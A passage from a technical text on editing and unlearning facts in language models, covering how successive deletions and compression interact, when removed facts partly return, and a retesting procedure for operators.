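Even a later deletion can bring back part of an earlier one. Take the engram method at full strength and, for simplicity, without reference texts. Deleting the Space Needle's key $(1, 1)$ from the identity matrix gives

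$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Space Needle's key, $(1, 1)$, now has the value $(0, 0)$, but only because the values of its two parts, $(0.5, -0.5)$ for $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ for $(0, 1)$, cancel. If the operator then deletes $(1, 0)$, its contribution disappears and the Space Needle's value becomes $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which restores half of the Seattle component. If the operator instead deletes $(1, 0)$ first and $(1, 1)$ second, the Space Needle ends at $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ ends at $(0, -0.5)$. The order would make no difference if the keys were perpendicular.

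Schessl looked for such effects in three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion parameters, using Kwon and colleagues' code and the strength they had chosen for TOFU, $\alpha = 0.6$. Kwon and colleagues had hypothesised that a set of deletions leads to the same state whatever order they are applied in. Schessl tested six facts: the cities where the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre, the Colosseum and the Brandenburg Gate stand, the organ that produces insulin, and the creator of the Python language. He derived the engram for each fact from four sentences, then used a held-out sentence with a gap to test whether the model could still fill in the answer.

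In the main sequence, Schessl deleted the facts about the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and insulin, once with all engrams computed from the original model and once with each engram recomputed on the model as edited so far. The final weights of the two runs differed by 61% to 71% of the total size of the edit. Engrams from the original model add up, so their order can't matter. To test whether order matters when engrams are recomputed, Schessl deleted each of two pairs of facts in both orders. The table shows the distance between the two resulting models for each pair, divided by the size of the combined edit.

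| Model | Eiffel Tower and Louvre | Eiffel Tower and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Order matters more for the related pair in every model, as the algebra suggests, though the comparison covers only one pair of each kind. The order can also affect facts that nobody deleted. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss on the Colosseum's city was 0.85 after deleting the two Paris landmarks in one order and 6.50 after deleting them in the other. For a one-token answer, those losses correspond to probabilities of about 43% and 0.15%.

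The evidence that a deleted fact returned comes mainly from Qwen2-0.5B. Its loss on the Eiffel Tower's city was 0.05 before any edit and 8.91 after that fact was deleted. The loss then fell to 5.21 after the Colosseum fact was deleted and to 4.85 after the insulin fact was deleted. If the answer is one token, its probability fell from 95% to 0.013% after the first deletion, then rose to 0.78% after the other two. The model would still rarely say "Paris", but the chance of finding the answer among 20 sampled responses would rise from 0.3% to about 15%. The model could therefore pass an extraction test after the first deletion and fail it after two more.

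In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss ended at 9.88, down from 13.20, although the Colosseum deletion had raised it. A loss of 9.88 still corresponds to a probability of only about one in 20,000. In the abstract, Schessl lists the fact's return among the findings that held in all three models, but TinyLlama had barely learned the fact to begin with (a loss of 6.03), and later deletions changed its loss by only about 0.3.

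The loss on the true answer also can't show whether the fact itself came back. The later deletions may have made the model more likely to name any city, in which case "London" would have become more likely too. This is a real possibility because the clearest return occurred in Qwen2-0.5B, the most heavily damaged model. The same strength $\alpha$ changed it about 2.4 times as much as the others, relative to its weights. Measuring the loss on a few wrong cities would help separate the two explanations.

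Schessl, the study's only author, used six facts, one main sequence and no repeated seeds. The study involved no random sampling, so anyone can reproduce the figures exactly, but they don't show how much the results would vary with other facts or wordings. The study also didn't try smaller values of $\alpha$, where the interactions should be weaker. In the algebra above, the interactions shrink with $\alpha^2$, while the deletions shrink only with $\alpha$.

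Schessl measured the covariance of the inputs to each layer for facts that the main sequence didn't delete. In all three models, it moved further from its original value with every deletion. For the Louvre in Qwen2-0.5B, the change was 1.24 times as large as the original covariance at first and 2.45 times as large by the end. Edits this heavy are an extreme case, but an adapter whose projection or hidden-state gate was fitted before them would have been using badly outdated vectors.

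### Successive removals in larger models

Han and colleagues found no such return when they used their consistency-aware method to remove knowledge of five public figures, one after another, from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each person's score fell to between 0.08 and 0.12 on removal and stayed between 0.06 and 0.12 through all later removals. Bruce Lee's score, for example, dropped from 0.86 to 0.11 and was 0.06 after they removed knowledge of Jackie Chan, a closely related person.

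The edits' shared target may explain much of this stability. All five push the model towards saying that it doesn't know, so when a later edit spills over to an earlier person, it tends to reinforce the refusal. The same spillover may explain the damage, described earlier, to people not yet removed. The model wasn't refusing everything, since the last person still scored 0.67 after four removals. An engram deletion has no target answer, so nothing pushes an earlier deletion back towards a refusal.

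The two studies also measure different things. Han and colleagues' result shows that the fact stayed suppressed in ordinary answers, for one set of five people in one order. It doesn't rule out a partial return of the kind Schessl found, because a rise in an answer's probability from 0.013% to 0.78% would hardly change the scores Han and colleagues report.

*KnowledgeSmith* tests five successive updates on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, once with editing and once with unlearning. Its main methods are AlphaEdit and a training method called ReLearn. The table shows accuracy on the first updated fact.

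| Updates so far | First fact, edited | First fact, unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | 54.5% | 37.7% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 40.5% |
| 4 | 53.8% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 53.5% | 27.2% |

The figures in the right-hand column don't show whether the model forgets the fact more thoroughly over time or the removal gradually fails. Accuracy here is the share of four-choice questions that the model answers correctly, so guessing gives 25%. The unlearning procedure redirects the model to a new answer, and the paper doesn't specify for these runs whether the old or the new answer counts as correct. If the new answer counts, the model lost the update but didn't necessarily return to the old answer. If the old answer counts, the model still knew the fact quite well after the first removal and forgot more of it later.

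The scores for the other facts suggest general damage. The fifth fact scored 34.2% immediately after its own unlearning, 20 points lower than the first fact at the same stage, and by then all five scored between 25% and 35%. In the editing runs, no fact lost more than 1.5 points. Determining whether an old answer returns requires reporting how often the model chooses that answer.

### Hundreds or thousands of later edits

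The combined effect of many edits depends on whether their side effects point in the same direction. Suppose each later ROME edit shifts the removed key's output by 5% of the size of the original removal. If all the shifts point the same way, 20 edits produce a total shift as large as the removal. If their directions are random, the total shift grows with the square root of the number of edits, so it takes about 400.

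Random shifts rarely point towards one particular answer, so after many edits the model is more likely to stop refusing and produce nonsense than to say "Seattle" again. This fits ROME's near-even scores after 10,000 edits, which suggest that GPT-J no longer distinguished the new answers from the old ones.

A later edit about the same subject is riskier than any of these. Facts about the same subject share a key in ROME, so an edit to the Space Needle's height replaces the value that made the model refuse to name its city. The search for the new value usually starts from the current one, which helps, but the objective doesn't require the model to keep refusing. The operator should add the prompt used for the removal, along with its refusal, to the objective of every later edit on that subject.

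MEMIT applies edits in batches and AlphaEdit protects earlier keys. Both methods reduce the damage from many edits, but AlphaEdit still broke down in Suresh and Hariharan's longer test. AlphaEdit's stored keys also go out of date when it changes several layers, because edits to the lower layers alter the inputs to the higher ones. An operator who stores the prompts can recompute the keys before each new edit.

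### Removing the old answer while writing a new one

An operator may want to replace an old fact and also weaken the old answer so that it is less likely to resurface. F-Learning first fine-tunes the model to forget the old fact, then trains it on the new one. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) combine the two steps in *CoME* because they suspect that a gap between forgetting and editing can distort the model's knowledge.

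Their method extends editors such as MEMIT. Besides the usual shift $\delta$ of the hidden state towards the new answer, CoME finds a shift $\delta'$ that makes the old answer likelier. Both shifts use the same prompt, so they share features that the model needs to produce any sensible answer. CoME estimates that shared part, $\delta''$, by projecting $\delta'$ onto the average direction of the two shifts. It then subtracts only the remainder:

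$$z' = h + \delta - \alpha(\delta' - \delta'')$$

If $\delta = (1, 0)$ and $\delta' = (0, 1)$, the shared part is $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the remainder is $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Jung and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$, which makes the total shift $(1.05, -0.05)$. This shift slightly strengthens the new answer and pushes slightly against the old one. To limit side effects, they subtract the remainder only in the 20% of coordinates where it is largest.

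The table gives their results for 10,000 simultaneous CounterFact edits on GPT-J, scored as in the earlier tables. PMET is a later variant of MEMIT that also accounts for the attention output when searching for the new values.

| Method | Direct prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.0 | 28.1 | 71.4 |
| F-Learning | 30.5 | 30.8 | 73.7 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
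| MEMIT with CoME | 99.4 | 91.1 | 73.2 |
| PMET | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 |
| PMET with CoME | 99.8 | 95.3 | 70.3 |

Subtracting the old answer raises the score on paraphrases by about 2.5 points and lowers it on neighbours by up to about a point. Forgetting first helps ordinary fine-tuning only a little. These scores compare two answers, so they show that the new answer wins more often, not that the old one is gone. The experiment made all the edits at once, so it also doesn't test whether CoME's replacements survive later edits.

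### Compression and fine-tuning

Operators often compress a model before they deploy it. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few levels. Four bits allow 16 levels, which are 0.133 apart when spaced evenly between −1 and 1. If an edit changes a weight from 0.34 to 0.29, both values round to 0.333 and the change is lost. If a weight lies close to the boundary between two levels, the same small edit moves it a full level. Over thousands of weights these errors partly cancel, so an edit can survive rounding even though no single weight preserves it exactly. Pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, can also remove parts of an edit.

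Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested how editing, unlearning and compression combine on Llama-3-8B. For two changes $i$ and $j$, let $s_{ij}$ be the success of one of them when $i$ comes first, and $s_{ji}$ its success when $j$ comes first. They use two measures:

$$\text{order-free error} = 1 - \max(s_{ij}, s_{ji}), \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = |s_{ij} - s_{ji}|$$

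(The printed formula has a minimum in place of the maximum, but the text and figures refer to the better order.) Combining MEMIT with the pruning method Wanda gave an error of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 0.24, so edits succeeded 95% of the time in the better order and 71% in the worse one. The model's MMLU score was the same in both orders, so general benchmarks can't show whether an edit has survived compression.

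The best order for compressing and editing a model depends on the compression method. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that edits usually succeeded more often when they pruned the model first. Quantising with AWQ worked better before editing, while GPTQ worked better after it. At four bits, at least 92% of edits succeeded with AWQ in either order, but fine-tuned edits combined with GPTQ succeeded 79% of the time in one order and 43% in the other.

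The unlearning experiments removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge and measured accuracy on WMDP. Unlearning generally works better before compression, because unlearning a compressed model is harder. With RMU, which disturbs the model's hidden states on hazardous text, accuracy stayed at or below 32% in either order for both pruning methods and AWQ, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With GPTQ, RMU's accuracy differed by 18 points between the two orders. With gradient difference, the order changed accuracy by 17 and 22 points for the two pruning methods.

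They also combined unlearning with batches of 50 edits to ordinary zsRE facts. The table converts their two measures into percentages, with the result for the better order before the slash. The order that works better for the edits isn't necessarily better for unlearning.

| Unlearning method | How the edits were made | Edits that succeeded | Accuracy on hazardous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | MEMIT | 97 / 96 | 29 / 30 |
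| RMU | Fine-tuning | 100 / 99 | 28 / 32 |
| RMU | LoRA | 100 / 100 | 29 / 29 |
| Gradient difference | MEMIT | 93 / 53 | 26 / 28 |
| Gradient difference | Fine-tuning | 99 / 32 | 29 / 29 |
| Gradient difference | LoRA | 100 / 44 | 30 / 54 |

RMU and the edits hardly interfere with each other. With gradient difference, more than half of the edits can fail if the two are applied in the wrong order. When gradient difference is combined with LoRA, the model may still answer 54% of the hazardous questions correctly, so most of the removal is lost or never takes effect. The edits had nothing to do with biology or cybersecurity, so these results only cover unrelated changes. The running example suggests that changes to related facts are more dangerous.

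Fine-tuning on 50 facts is also a small change compared with adapting a model to a new task. The retraining experiments described earlier show that longer training, even on harmless text, can bring removed knowledge back. If the removal uses a detachable adapter, the operator should keep it attached during fine-tuning. Otherwise, the adapter will later be applied to weights that were fine-tuned without it.

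### A maintenance procedure

Periodically rebuilding a hosted model from weights without any removals, as suggested earlier, is also the safest way to protect earlier removals. Schessl's results offer some support for this. In Qwen3-0.6B, the loss on the fact of which city the Louvre is in, which nobody had deleted, ended at 2.82 with engrams from the original model and at 6.93 with recomputed engrams.

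Whenever the model changes, the steps should follow this order:

1. Finish any fine-tuning, since it affects the most weights and can undo removals.
2. Compute factual corrections, removals and repairs as one batch, and check how far each falls short of its target. A repair and a removal that both fall short probably conflict.
3. Recompute projections from the new model's activations, then retrain or recalibrate the adapters and gates.
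4. Compress the model. If edits survive the chosen compression method badly, try compressing before step 2 and compare.
5. Test the compressed version, because that is the one people will use.

For each removal, the operator should store the complete written request and the target answer. Stored keys and hidden states are less useful because they are specific to one version of the model. The operator should also store the weight change, in order to subtract it later if needed, and the test results from before and after the removal. These results should include the probability of the old answer, because a pass or fail on the generated text would have missed most of the change in Qwen2-0.5B. They should also include the probabilities of two or three wrong answers of the same kind, which help show whether a later rise in the old answer's probability is specific to the removed fact.

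After each change, it is best to retest every earlier removal. Five hundred removals with five prompts each come to only 2,500 short prompts. If the full extraction tests are too slow for that, the operator can measure the old answer's probability for every removal and run the full tests only on those where it has clearly risen, for example tripled.

The weight change also helps to find removals at risk. Let $k_j$ be the current key of an earlier removal, $r_j$ the shift that the removal made, and $\Delta$ the new change to the same layer. The ratio

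$$\frac{\|\Delta k_j\|}{\|r_j\|}$$

compares the disturbance with the removal. In the running example, the repair gives a ratio of 1. A high ratio doesn't mean that the answer has returned, because the disturbance may point elsewhere, but it shows where to look first. Removals that share a subject, relation or answer with the new edit also belong near the top of the list.

Similarity isn't a sufficient guide, though. In both models where the Eiffel Tower fact became more likely again, its loss fell after a fact about insulin was deleted. An operator who can't test everything should therefore also test a random sample of earlier removals. If 5% of a large number of removals have failed, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

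When a retest fails, it is better to go back to the last version that passed and compute the failed removal together with the change that broke it. Another edit on top of the current model can disturb the other removals. If the failed removal and the later change still conflict when computed together, the operator can try another layer, accept some damage to the neighbouring fact, or handle the removal with a gate that checks the prompt text.
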